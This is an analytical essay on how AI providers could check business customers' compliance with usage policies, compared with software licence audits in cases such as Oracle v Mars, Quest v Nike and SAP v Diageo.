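# How AI providers could verify that API and enterprise customers obey acceptable use terms

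## What usage terms forbid and what it takes to check them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make large AI models and sell businesses access to them, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send text to the model and receive text back. The contract includes acceptable use terms, which many providers publish as a "usage policy". These terms list what customers may not do with the model, such as breaking into computers or tracking people without their consent. Checking whether a bank, a software firm or a ministry follows the terms is much harder than writing them, because much of what they forbid happens where the provider does not see it.

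Operators of public computers, websites and social media platforms used acceptable use policies long before AI developers did, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. All ten leading AI developers in a 2023 Stanford index published their prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Klyman still saw some value in unenforced rules, since most customers are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule anyway. If that is right, verification matters most for the minority who would not follow a rule on their own, and for anyone who needs to identify them.

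A provider can ask customers beforehand what they intend to do or monitor what they do afterwards, and OpenAI has tried both. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), developers had to register their applications with the company until November 2022, when OpenAI dropped the requirement and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. In October 2026 it set out approval requirements for users in national security and law enforcement, and for companies that pass direct access to its models on to others. How well either approach works depends on who holds the evidence.

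### The contract chain

Suppose an insurance company buys access to a model through a cloud company and builds a tool for its claims handlers. A handler pastes in a medical file and asks whether the insurer should pay the claim. The handler is the end user, the insurer is the enterprise customer, the cloud company is a reseller, and the company that made the model is the provider. The request goes from the handler's screen to the insurer's software, which typically adds its own instructions, then to the cloud company, and finally to the model, wherever it runs.

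Contractual duties follow the same path. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer build the model into products for its own users, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and forbid resale without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who reach Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud company or inside another firm's product. A customer who buys through a reseller may still have a direct contract with the provider. Anthropic (2024), for example, had its own commercial terms for customers who came through Google's cloud. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract text, likewise make the customer responsible for its end users. On paper, then, the provider has a claim against the insurer for whatever the handler does.

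What each party can see is another matter. In a typical arrangement it looks roughly like this:

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| End user (the claims handler) | The request, the answer and often what happens to the claim | The insurer's other traffic; perhaps even which provider's model gave the answer |
| Enterprise customer (the insurer) | Who sent the request, its own logs, and the decision that followed | How the provider's monitoring scored the request |
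| Cloud reseller | The customer's billing identity and the volume of its traffic; the text as well, if it runs the model and its contracts allow it to look | Who the handler is; what the insurer decided |
| Provider | The account behind a request, and the text if it passes through the provider's systems | The handler's name; anything that happens after the answer |

The provider's row is the weakest for this purpose, and cloud sales can weaken it further. Klyman found that developers' contracts with cloud companies often included use restrictions, but that outsiders could not tell how far those contracts altered the published policy. Services that resell raw access make checking harder still, since one account may serve thousands of people the provider cannot identify. OpenAI's new approval rule covers these services. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) reports that they must keep safeguards in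 line with OpenAI's own, investigate possible violations, and block users whom another such service has banned. The insurer in the example would not need approval, because it only builds the model into its own tool.

Even when text reaches the provider, the provider may not keep it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, usually with stated exceptions. It can still screen the request during processing, but it cannot go back to it three months later, when a journalist or regulator asks what the customer was doing. The provider may still have telemetry, which is usage data that a product records automatically and reports to the seller or stores for inspection, such as how many requests an account sent, when, and to which model. Telemetry can show that an account's traffic tripled in March without showing why.

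### Restrictions sorted by the evidence they need

Some restrictions concern only who the customer is. Anthropic bars companies headquartered or incorporated in regions it does not support, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it also bars entities controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in those regions. Anthropic added the ownership test in 2025 because firms from places such as China kept reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). A provider can check this kind of rule against company registers and shareholder records before the first request, without reading any prompts. However, tracing indirect ownership through several holding companies takes work, and the result becomes outdated when the shares change hands.

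Other restrictions concern what the text says. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to "depict or request" sexual acts. A prompt or response can break such a rule by itself, whatever the customer does later. These restrictions suit a classifier, a model that scores text or activity for signs of a given kind of misuse. The score is still only evidence, and Anthropic warns that triggering one of its real-time blocks does not by itself indicate a violation.

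Many of the more serious prohibitions can't be checked from the text of prompts and responses alone, though they seem to be. The text can show that an activity needs permission, but confirming that permission was given requires a document kept elsewhere. Anthropic bans the discovery or exploitation of vulnerabilities in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner", and allows the same work where the owner has agreed to it. A security firm on a paid test and a criminal hacker could send identical prompts, and the only difference would be a signed letter in the firm's files. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* similarly bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and Anthropic exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account.

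Other terms restrict what customers do with outputs afterwards. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to supply training material for models meant to replace its own. The ban covers labels, scores and rankings, including outputs obtained for another reason and "later used or supplied" for training. But OpenAI permits research, evaluation and benchmarking, so a company may ask the model to grade ten thousand answers from its own system to measure the system's quality. If the company uses those grades in a training run the following quarter, it breaks the terms, even though the traffic OpenAI received is the same. The proof would be in the records of that training run, on the customer's servers.

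A last kind of restriction requires the customer to have some safeguard in place. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. Anthropic's rule is more exact and requires that a qualified person, with the training to judge the output and the authority to change it, "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone acts on it. The insurer's tool falls under this rule, but Anthropic waives the prior review, where the law permits, for decisions wholly favourable to the individual. The insurer may therefore pay a claim on the model's recommendation alone, but a person must first review any recommendation to refuse the claim or pay a reduced amount. The provider might see a recommendation to refuse, but it could not see whether a trained adjuster then spent twenty minutes on the file or clicked through forty files in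 that time. Only the insurer's own records could show that, if it can be shown at all.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and found requirements for high-stakes uses at all of them except DeepSeek. Some rules now cover machinery too. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced controls for models that take physical actions on their own, including a requirement that hazardous equipment stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to the service. An engineer can test this by cutting the connection, which is probably easier than verifying that the adjuster is paying attention.

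A provider can ask a customer for self-certification of its internal safeguards, a signed statement that it complies, made without outside inspection. This costs little, but its reliability depends on the signer's honesty and knowledge of the firm. A third-party audit takes more work, because an independent firm must examine the customer's records or systems and report what it finds. The auditor can keep the underlying files from the provider, which matters a great deal to a customer such as an insurer that holds medical histories.

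Two problems make any of these terms harder to check. First, Davidson and colleagues complain that the terms are often both highly specific and vague, so researchers have to guess what the company intended. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a word like "meaningfully". Second, the published terms may not be the ones that apply. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions that hold only for the approved partner, use and conditions. A prompt that breaches one customer's contract can be allowed under another's, so a checker must first find out which contract is in force.

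### Counting copies and judging purposes

Software vendors have checked on their business customers for decades, generally under an audit clause, a contract term that lets the seller inspect the customer's records or systems. A typical audit checks a licence that limits the number of installations or named users. The auditor counts what the customer runs, subtracts what it has paid for and puts a price on the difference. The two sides may fight bitterly over the counting rules, but the dispute is about a number, and an installed copy generally stays on the disk, where an auditor can find it.

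A customer can comply with acceptable use terms across ten million requests or seriously breach them with one. Whether a request breaches the terms often depends on the customer's purpose, and Anthropic states that its policy concerns how customers use its products and does not exclude any industry as such. Evidence of purpose can be found in project documents, job titles, other requests from the same session, and the list of people who received a report. An auditor would have to collect and interpret this evidence, which requires looking much further into a customer's affairs than counting installations does, and the customer could contest the auditor's judgement.

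Enforcing usage terms can also reduce an AI provider's revenue, because a provider that finds a customer planning cyberattacks has to restrict or drop a paying account. A software vendor that finds a license shortfall sends an invoice, and payment usually settles the matter.

### Detecting, proving and assuring

"Verification" of usage terms can mean three different tasks, and the evidence that suffices for one may be useless for another.

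Detection means finding grounds for suspicion early enough to act, and the standard of proof is low. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A classifier's alert and a reviewer's reading of the conversation could be enough. Routine abuse monitoring, in which software and sometimes people review prompts and responses, is designed to produce this kind of evidence.

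Proving a breach is harder when the customer denies it. To end a contract for material breach, Anthropic must send a notice detailing the breach and give the customer 30 days to cure it. If the parties cannot settle a dispute within 45 days, either may take it to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. Anthropic would then need to show what the customer was doing. The customer holds most of the evidence, although the terms oblige it to answer reasonable requests for information. Prompts and responses count as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic must destroy promptly on request, except for backups and whatever the law requires it to keep. Unless another document in the contract provides otherwise, a customer under suspicion could therefore ask Anthropic to delete the evidence against it.

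A provider can often avoid having to prove a breach. Anthropic, for example, may end the contract for convenience on 30 days' notice, without alleging one. Proof becomes hard to avoid when somebody has to pay. If a third party sues Anthropic over a customer's forbidden use, the terms require the customer to bear the cost of the defence, which gives the customer a strong reason to dispute that the use was forbidden.

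Assurance, the third task, means giving someone good reason to believe that no breach occurred. Detecting breaches, even many of them, does not provide this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but a count of bans cannot show how many breaches went unnoticed, and a rise in the count could mean more misuse or better detection.

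Sampling requests gives only limited assurance. If a reviewer reads *n* requests chosen at random and finds no breach, the breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence (the statistical "rule of three"). A sample of 3,000 with no breaches is therefore consistent with a rate of one in a thousand. For a customer that sends ten million requests a month, that is as many as 10,000 bad requests, and even one may be too many if it concerns a weapon. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach on sight and that the traffic includes everything the customer did, with no second account elsewhere. Sampling would not help with the point that matters most to the insurer's policyholders, which is whether a qualified person had looked at the claims it refused, because a reviewer could not learn that even by reading every request.

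## Audits by the vendor: Oracle and Mars, Quest and Nike

Software vendors have struggled for decades to detect breaches of their licences because only the customer holds the evidence. Many business programs run on the customer's own computers, and the customer can install them from a master copy as often as it likes. A vendor that has sold 500 licences may not know whether 500 people use the program or 5,000. According to ACC Docket's *Software License Non-Compliance and Audits*, vendors argue that they would never learn of a breach without a right to inspect, and that unlicensed copying can threaten a software company's survival. Some of this copying is unintentional, since many employees do not know what their company's contract permits.

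### How a licence audit runs

An audit starts with a letter. In a sample that Mott reproduces in *Surviving Third Party Vendor Software Audits*, the vendor thanks the customer for its business, announces a "software license review", asks for a reply within three days and hopes to finish within 30 days. The customer may not recognise this as the start of a dispute. According to *Software and Data Audits* (Assmus and Vanryckeghem, 2019), vendors often present an audit as a chance to save money and write to the salesperson's usual contact instead of the legal department.

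The two sides then argue about how the inspection will run, because the audit clause may settle very little. Assmus and Vanryckeghem give an example of a clause that favours the vendor. The vendor must give ten days' notice, and the customer must cooperate, provide "access to information" and pay any excess fees within 30 days. If the customer does not pay, the vendor may end support, the licences or the whole agreement. Nothing in the clause limits which machines the auditor may search, or how. Customers try to set such limits through a confidentiality agreement. Mott describes an audit by TIBCO, which makes software that connects other programs. The client rejected the confidentiality terms on offer, attached its own security policies to a new agreement and used the negotiation to narrow the search.

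The auditor may send a questionnaire, interview staff, visit the site or run a script. Some audits involve all of these, in several rounds. The script is a program that searches the customer's computers for the vendor's software and lists what it finds. This is quick, but the customer has to run someone else's code on its systems. TIBCO's customer refused. It searched its own machines using a list of keywords from KPMG, the accounting firm that ran the audit for TIBCO, and filled in a form for the machines that were running the software. KPMG then interviewed the staff responsible and took screenshots.

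A customer that does its own search can leave things out, so KPMG checked the list in two ways. It confirmed that the listed programs were running on the machines named. It also asked for a list of every active machine *without* TIBCO software, picked some at random and checked that the software was absent. Assurance that a customer has hidden nothing requires this second kind of check, which means inspecting machines that don't have the software if the customer is honest.

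KPMG put its count into a draft report, and the client had up to 21 business days to comment before TIBCO saw it. The report listed installations without comparing them with the licences the client had bought. TIBCO made that comparison itself, and any claim of a shortfall came from it. The price of a shortfall can also be disputed. ACC Docket warns that some contracts let the vendor charge its current list price where the customer used to pay a discounted one. Many of the vendor Attachmate's contracts added interest at 12 per cent a year.

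KPMG then withdrew, and the client and TIBCO negotiated. Assmus and Vanryckeghem, who advise on such disputes, write that an 80 per cent cut in the claim "is not out of bounds". A vendor's opening figure is therefore a poor guide to what the customer owes. In return for paying, the customer usually wants a release from all past claims, no admission of liability and a period without another audit. TIBCO once sought $22 million from GAIN Capital, a trading firm. GAIN disputed KPMG's count and countersued for fraud before the two sides settled.

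### Oracle and Mars

In September 2014 the database vendor Oracle began a licence review of the confectionery company Mars. A law firm that advises Oracle's customers quotes the audit clause in an article on Mondaq. It let Oracle audit "Client's use of the Programs" at its own expense, no more than once a year, during business hours and without unreasonable interference in Mars's business. If Mars had underpaid, Oracle would invoice the difference at Mars's normal corporate discount.

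This is a fairly mild audit clause, and the dispute was over the word "use". Mars ran VMware, which divides one physical server into several virtual ones and can move a running program from one physical server to another. Oracle charged for every processor on which its programs were "installed and/or running". Mondaq's *VMware Virtualization and the Oracle Audit* quotes a letter from the court file in which an Oracle lawyer argued that a program is installed wherever it is "available for use", and that VMware made Oracle's database available on every processor in the environment. On this reading, Mars owed fees for servers with no Oracle software on them, and Oracle wanted to know how many there were.

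Mars replied that such servers were "not probative of Mars' use of Oracle software" and fell outside the audit. It otherwise cooperated, handing over 233,089 pages of documents between 13 May and 2 September 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe*. Oracle nevertheless accused Mars of a material breach for delaying and refusing the review, and threatened to terminate the licence in 30 days. The contract allowed termination only if Mars was in material breach and had failed to fix it. Mars had about 2,000 databases at stake, according to Thompson (2016), in *Mars Inc. sue Oracle over audit tactics*. It sued in San Francisco in October 2015 and asked the court to limit the audit.

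On 16 December 2015 the two companies agreed to drop the case. Computer Weekly reported an out-of-court settlement, which CIO's *What does an Oracle audit look like* described as likely, but neither gave its terms. No judge ruled on what "use" meant. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think a Californian court would very probably have rejected Oracle's reading, and they know of no case in which Oracle has sued a customer over it. But they are paid to defend audited companies, and nearly all public information about the dispute comes from Mars's court filings. Oracle did not respond to CIO's request for comment.

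Oracle conflated whether Mars had to pay for servers that did not run Oracle's software with whether Oracle could inspect those servers. Its case for payment looks weak, because the contract tied the fee to processors where the software was installed or running. Its case for inspection was stronger than its critics allow. If a program can move between servers after an audit, an auditor who has data for only one server has to take the customer's word about the others. A random check like the one KPMG made for TIBCO could have dealt with this. But Mars had good reason to refuse even a list of its VMware servers, because under Oracle's theory it would have owed fees for every server on the list.

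Other customers have since faced the same demand. *Oracle's Newest Java Audit Demand*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, criticizes Oracle for refusing to sell a Java subscription unless the buyer provides a map of its VMware servers, even though the subscription's price doesn't depend on VMware. The lawyers expect Oracle to use the map to build a separate and much larger claim.

Mars's objection would be stronger against an AI provider, because much of the evidence about forbidden purposes is in systems separate from the model, such as an insurer's claims files or the records of a rival model's training run. If the contract let the provider audit only "use" of the model, the customer could refuse to open these systems on the same grounds as Mars, and it would have a good chance of being right. The provider would need to negotiate the right to inspect them before any dispute arose. It would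 also have to say what it would do with anything else it found, since a customer will not hand over information that it expects to be used against it.

The 233,089 pages did not end the dispute, because Oracle and Mars disagreed about a definition, which no number of documents could settle. Dave Welch of the consultancy House of Brick thought that producing so many pages probably broke Oracle's promise not to interfere with the customer's business. Similarly, a security firm under suspicion could send an AI provider several million logged prompts but leave out the letter that shows whether the owner of the target system had agreed to the test.

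### Quest and Nike

Quest makes database management tools. Nike had licensed them since November 2001, buying a fixed number of licences for each product. Quest Software's *Complaint* (2018), filed in a federal court in Oregon that April, alleged that a January 2017 audit had found Nike using Quest's software far beyond those numbers, in some cases with pirated licence keys. Quest sued for breach of contract, copyright infringement and circumvention of its licence checks, with the amount of damages to be determined at trial.

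Quest had asked Nike for $15,646,191.55, as Gibbons reported in *Nike hit back at Quest* (2018). That was about 45 times the $348,664.74 that Nike said in its counterclaim it believed it owed for the same software. Nike had offered to pay the smaller amount in September 2017, and it denied using pirated keys.

Much of the disagreement concerned people who could have used the software but had not. Nike had let Quest and Deloitte, the firm helping with the audit, run scripts on its systems without first checking what the scripts did. Nike later concluded that the results covered every person and machine with access to a server that stored a Quest program, including cyber-security staff who needed that access but had no use for a database tool. Nike then made its own list of people who had run a Quest program without a licence.

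The rest of the gap arose because Quest had added four years of interest at 9 per cent, a year of maintenance, charges for free and trial versions, and a threefold multiplier for software allegedly unlocked with pirated keys. Nike said the contract allowed none of this. The published totals therefore cannot show how much of the gap came from counting access instead of use.

Each side could find support in the contract. The audit clause applied if Nike had "caused or permitted access to or use of the System" by people without authorisation, and it required payment "for all such unauthorized users". Quest relied on the word "access", while Nike relied on "users", which it took to mean people or machines that had caused a program to run. Quest's reading is plausible, since "such" seems to refer to everyone who had been given access, but under it Nike would have to pay for a forensic investigator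 who never opened the program. The law firm Hunton gives a clearer example. A customer buys ten seats and by mistake puts the software on a server that 30 people can reach, 20 of whom never use it and never would. The customer has clearly broken the terms, but courts generally compensate a seller only for actual economic harm, and the 20 people who never used the software may have caused none.

Quest's control over Nike's software maintenance gave it more leverage than the contract's wording did. In December 2017, while the compliance process was still open, Quest refused to renew that maintenance, which included security updates. Nike called the refusal an attempt to force it to pay money it did not owe. The parties eventually settled on confidential terms, according to Robins Kaplan's *In No Uncertain Terms*, so the court never decided who counts as a user.

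A later case against Quest got a little further. Fairview Health Services, a non-profit, told Quest in December 2019 that it would not renew its support for the product Active Roles, and an audit followed. *Quest software audit goes to court* (Gibbons, 2020) reports that Quest counted 107,145 user accounts, although Fairview had just under 35,000 staff. Fairview held 38,081 licences, and Quest wanted $4.18 million for the difference. Some of the accounts existed only for testing, and Fairview said that many of the others neither used the software nor were controlled by it.

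According to Tactical Law Group's *Quest Scores Split Decision In Fairview Health Case* (2021), the judge refused Fairview's request to dismiss Quest's claims for breach of contract and copyright infringement. Fairview had argued that using too many licences was not a breach, because its contract provided for extra payment if it did so. The judge answered that refusing to pay could be a breach, and that Quest had plausibly argued that exceeding the number went beyond what the licence allowed. But she also found, on the evidence so far, that the newer agreement Quest relied on covered only 2,700 of the 38,081 licences. A vendor's claims can therefore have a sound legal basis even when its count is doubtful.

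An AI provider is better placed than Quest, at least when requests pass through its own servers. It knows which accounts have used the model and how often, so it doesn't have to guess from a list of people with access. It still has difficulty establishing what the model was used for. Suppose it suspects a retailer of using the model to track individual shoppers without their consent, and it runs a script that lists every employee with both a key to the model and access to the shop's camera footage. The script might return 400 names. All 400 employees could have tracked shoppers, but the list contains no evidence that any of them did. An investigator could use the list to decide where to look next, but it would be very weak proof of a breach.

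A provider that acted on such a list too early could also do more damage than Quest did. Software still runs without maintenance, but a product built on an API stops working as soon as the provider cuts off the account. The retailer might have to give in within hours, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

Another complaint against Quest comes from HealthEquity, which took over WageWorks. HealthEquity says that after an earlier audit, WageWorks asked Quest which controls it should introduce. According to Mondaq's *Audit Customer Sues Quest Alleging Predatory Audit Tactics*, the company followed the advice and limited access with a separate key for each seat, but Quest pursued it again a few years later. This is the customer's account, but if it is accurate, Quest gave its customers a reason to ignore its advice. An AI provider that recommends safeguards should give customers some credit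 for them at the next inspection, or few will pay to install them.

### 118 Data v IDS

In November 2014 the English High Court considered how far an audit clause reached, in *118 Data Resource v IDS Data Services*. The case is closer to AI than the two American disputes because the licence restricted how the customer used the product as well as how much of it the customer could pass on. The companies were rivals that sold contact details of British businesses. 118 Data Resource had licensed its database to IDS in 2009 and allowed IDS to license parts of it to its own customers. But IDS could give each customer only a limited number of records, and could give none to certain competitors, including Thomson Directories.

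Osborne Clarke (2014) recounts that in late 2013 it became clear that IDS had supplied Thomson Directories all the same. 118 suspected that IDS had also broken the limit on records but could not prove it, so it turned to its audit clause. The clause let any authorised representative of 118, on reasonable notice, visit the premises where IDS used the database and check that IDS was keeping to the agreement. IDS refused entry. 118 asked the court to order IDS to let it in, and wanted to see all of IDS's customer contracts, its financial information and the extracts supplied to each customer.

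The judge accepted that 118 could send one of its own employees, even though that employee might learn something useful to a competitor, because the contract did not require an independent inspector. But he was not satisfied about the purpose of the visit. Another clause allowed 118 to approve IDS's standard terms but not to see its customers' names or the prices they paid, and he concluded that the parties had not meant the audit clause to give 118 access to that information. The contract also did not say how to limit the search to relevant material or what 118 could do if it found a breach. He declined to make the order, which would have required the court to write those rules itself.

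118 thus lost its application even though one breach had already come to light. The judge refused an order before trial but left the trial judge free to take a different view. SCL's *Audit Clauses in Licences* (2014) points this out, even though IDS's own solicitors wrote it. Assmus and Vanryckeghem therefore go too far when they summarise the decision as a ruling that the clause gave "no audit right". Counsel's *118 Data Resource Ltd v IDS Data Services Ltd and others* gives the more exact summary that 118 had not shown "a sufficiently clear case" for what it wanted to do. According to CMS's *Scoping audit clauses*, another English dispute over the width of an audit clause, between Transport for Greater Manchester and the supplier of its tram system, also depended largely on the facts and the wording.

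An AI provider might easily write 118's clause. But a court may hesitate to enforce a general right to check compliance with the usage policy because it sounds broad. The insurer's files hold medical histories of people who have no contract with the provider and may not know that it exists, and a bank's files hold its account holders' financial affairs. The insurer could object that the clause does not say which files the provider may open, who may read them or what happens to the copies. It might add that data protection law forbids it to hand over the files, whatever it has signed.

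The provider may also be a competitor, as 118 was, because some AI companies sell finished products in the same markets as the businesses that build on their models. A legal publisher whose research tool runs on such a company's model would not want the provider's staff to read its lawyers' prompts. IDS pointed out that if 118 obtained IDS's customer files through the audit clause, nothing would stop 118 from using them commercially, whereas a party that obtains documents through disclosure in a lawsuit may use them only for that lawsuit. A provider with a vague clause might therefore do better to sue and seek the documents through disclosure, but that would take a long time, too long to stop a cyberattack.

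### Audits as a source of revenue

Many customers believe that vendors audit them chiefly to make money. The best evidence for this is a 2015 deposition reported by ACC Docket. In it, a manager testified that the "compliance managers" at Attachmate and three sister companies had a revenue target of $100 million. These managers, all law graduates, had to find that sum through what the company called "checkups" of existing customers. Gibbons adds that the investment firm that owned Quest during the Nike dispute had previously owned Attachmate.

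The timing of audits also suggests a commercial motive. *Adventures in Audits, Part Two*, by Garrou and Maynard (2023), two lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, describes vendors that start an audit when they sense that a customer is about to leave. The audit costs the vendor almost nothing and might keep the customer, or at least bring in a last payment. Fairview's account of its dispute fits this pattern. Other vendors audit when the customer faces a deadline and has no staff to spare for a dispute about servers. Ambiguous terms also help vendors. Fortune's *Oracle plays hardball* (2015) reported that one unnamed customer accused Oracle of keeping its rules on VMware vague on purpose. The article also noted that vendors encourage customers to try new features, which helps create the overuse they later bill for.

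Audits can still find money owed. Nike accused Quest of bad faith but accepted that it owed almost $350,000. Sometimes the vendor is wrong. Phoenix Technologies demanded more than $100 million from VMware, the customer in that dispute, and after two years a jury found that VMware owed nothing.

Many figures exist on how often vendors audit their customers, but they are hard to trust. In a 2026 Flexera survey, 48 per cent of organisations said a vendor had audited them in the past year, and 44 per cent had spent more than $1 million on audits over three years (*Only 31% of Organizations Have Visibility into AI Software as Spend Surges*, 2026). Channel Insider's *Flexera Report Finds AI Spend Rising as ITAM Visibility Lags* adds that the share reporting an audit by Oracle rose from 24 to 38 per cent in a year. But more than half of the organisations had over 10,000 employees, according to Flexera's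 *2026 State of ITAM Report* (2026), so the survey is weak evidence about smaller firms. Mott reports that over half of audits lead to extra payments and almost a fifth to payments above $1 million. Flexera sells licence management tools and Mott advises companies under audit, so both benefit if audits look frequent and expensive. Settlements are usually confidential, so outsiders have no reliable average for how far the final payment falls below the first demand.

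Vendors can afford to audit so many customers because most audits end in an extra payment, so auditing probably covers its own cost. An AI provider that checks what customers use its models for has no shortfall to invoice, so every inspection is an expense, and it would probably carry out few of them. Customers ought to have less reason to suspect its motives, but they may still worry about what the inspectors learn. Anyone who studies how a bank built its claims tool will also find out which rival models the bank uses and what it might buy next. ACC Docket advises customers to limit every audit so that the vendor cannot look for sales opportunities or competitors' software, and an AI provider's customers would be wise to ask for the same limits.

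Audits also affect companies that never receive an audit letter. Mott reports that 75 per cent of customers admit that fear of an audit makes them more likely to buy licences they don't need, which brings software vendors extra revenue. Fear of an AI audit might deter a customer with bad intentions, but it might also lead a careful security firm to give up permitted tests to avoid explaining them to an inspector.

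ACC Docket's preferred compromise is for customers to audit themselves and send the vendor a certificate, a summary or the full findings. The vendor's staff never enter the server room and the customer's confidential files stay where they are, but the vendor has to rely on a count made by the company that would pay for any excess use.

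## Customers who measure themselves: SAP and Diageo, IBM's metering tool

A vendor that lets customers measure their own use needs some reason to trust their figures. SAP, which makes business software, required the drinks company Diageo by contract to report excess use, and the two ended up in court over whether there had been any. IBM requires its customers to run a metering program and charges them far more if they don't.

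### SAP v Diageo

In May 2004 Diageo licensed mySAP ERP, a suite of programs for managing its operations, finances and staff. The price depended on how many "Named Users" Diageo had and which category each belonged to. Diageo also bought SAP PI, a program that carries messages between SAP's systems and other software, and paid for it by the volume of messages. By November 2015 it had paid SAP between £50 million and £61 million, according to Kemp IT Law's *Indirect Software Licensing* (2020).

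The contract relied on Diageo to notice and report its own overuse. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2017) quotes clause 3.2, which required Diageo to "inform SAP promptly" if its usage exceeded what a schedule to the contract allowed. Under clause 6.2, Diageo would pay extra fees at its negotiated prices or, where it had none, at SAP's current list prices. If the overuse was accidental, Diageo instead had to stop at once, and the two companies would then try to agree on fair compensation. The same applied if an employee exceeded his authority and Diageo gained nothing from it.

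These fees were due "from the date on which the unauthorised usage was first identified". If they only began to build up on that date, a customer that never checked its usage would owe nothing for the years before someone else checked it. On that reading, the duty to report in clause 3.2 gave Diageo little reason to look for overuse.

Hunton & Williams' *Heightened Audit Risk for Users of mySAP ERP and Other SAP Products* (2017) recounts that Diageo hired Deloitte in 2011 to build two systems on a Salesforce platform. Connect let Diageo's customers order online instead of phoning a call centre. Gen2 let its sales staff manage customer visits on an iPad. Neither group logged in to SAP's suite, but both systems exchanged messages with it through SAP PI, a program that connects other systems to the suite. Diageo read its contract to mean that it had nothing to report, because it had paid for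 both the suite and SAP PI.

SAP sued Diageo in October 2015. It sought £54,503,578 in licence fees and £3,955,954 in interest, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP, against Diageo in indirect licensing case*. SAP argued that each of the 5,800 people who ordered through Connect needed a professional Named User licence, at £9,400. Those licences would total about £54.5 million, so the Connect customers seem to account for almost the entire claim.

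In February 2017 Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled that Diageo owed SAP additional fees. The schedule priced the suite only by Named User, so she concluded that nobody else could use or access it. The contract defined a Named User as someone authorised to access the software "directly or indirectly", but it didn't define "use" or "access". She took "use" to mean applying or manipulating the software, and "access" to mean "acquiring visibility of, or connection to" it. At each stage of an order, Connect sent messages to SAP's suite or received them from it, so the person placing the order was accessing the suite indirectly, without a licence.

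Diageo argued that SAP PI was a "gatekeeper" licence, which covered anyone who connected through it. Constellation Research's *SAP Wins Major Court Victory Over 'Indirect Access'* reports SAP's reply that the program was only a "conduit" and could not do the work of the systems it connected. The judge agreed with SAP. The contract priced SAP PI separately, so its fee came on top of the Named User fees.

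Under the judge's ruling, whether a customer needed a licence depended on how they placed the order. When a customer phoned the old call centre, one of Diageo's Named Users typed the order into SAP's software, and the judge found that the customer had not interacted with the software at all. Once Diageo replaced the employee with a website, a customer placing the same order needed a licence.

The judge did not accept SAP's price and left the amount to a later stage of the trial. She found that Connect customers were not professional users, because they could only order products and manage their own accounts, and that no other category in the contract fitted them. Such portals were not generally available in 2004, when the parties drew up the categories. The lawyer Robin Fry told Computer Weekly that after 16 months of litigation nobody yet knew which licence Diageo had needed or what it cost.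 Diageo would not have known what to count even if it had wanted to report its excess use in 2012.

Barry Sookman thinks the judge could easily have decided the other way. The contract gave Diageo a general right to use the software, and the schedule might only have set the price for each category of user. If no category covered the Connect customers, Diageo would owe nothing for them. He also objects that the ruling lets SAP invent a category afterwards and choose its price. He is persuasive about the price, but less so about the duty to report, because clause 3.2 tied authorised usage to the schedule and Diageo should at least have raised a portal for 5,800 outsiders with SAP before it went live.

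But few customers would have raised it, given what SAP might ask for in return. SAP sought more than $600 million from the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev over direct and indirect use, according to ACC Docket. The two companies settled, and Computerworld could not determine how much the brewer had paid, if anything.

### SAP changes the unit

In April 2018 SAP (2018) announced that customers could keep paying for indirect access by the user or switch to paying by the document. According to the law firm Scott & Scott, SAP charges for nine types of document, such as sales and invoices, and customers pay for the number they can process in 12 months. If an order creates a document, it no longer matters whether a customer, an employee or a bot placed it. SAP also separated its licence sales department from its auditors and planned tools to let customers measure their own usage.

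Many customers distrusted SAP by then. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SAP's account or audit teams had sometimes known of these connected systems, or even supported introducing them, without mentioning that they might cost extra. In SAP's own press release, Gianmaria Perancin, who chaired a network of SAP user groups, welcomed the new prices. But he wanted reassurance that customers who had believed they were correctly licensed would not face new costs. Without that reassurance, a careful customer might prefer not to use the measuring tools.

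AI agents have since reopened the dispute. SAP barred outside agents from calling its interfaces directly in April 2026 and began blocking such calls in June, according to Huxiu's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026). Salesforce then demonstrated an agent that entered suppliers into an SAP system by itself. Salesforce said the agent had followed the rules because it used the ordinary user interface rather than the protected ones. Experts disagreed over whether this clearly breached the policy's spirit or fell into a grey area, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026). SAP's technology chief has said that other companies' agents can connect through SAP's "agent gateway", according to Tredger's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI adoption* (2026). SAP can count the traffic through this gateway itself, so it no longer needs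 the customer to report it.

### An AI customer's own users

Businesses that build a model into their own products are in much the same position as Diageo. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example adds a chat window for its policyholders. The policyholders have no account with the provider, but the insurer's software passes their questions to the model, so by the judge's test they are accessing it indirectly. An AI provider would rarely have to argue this, since terms such as Anthropic's expressly cover people who use the model through another firm's product. The parties also wouldn't need to argue about what each policyholder owes, because providers typically charge for the amount of text a model processes, whoever sent it.

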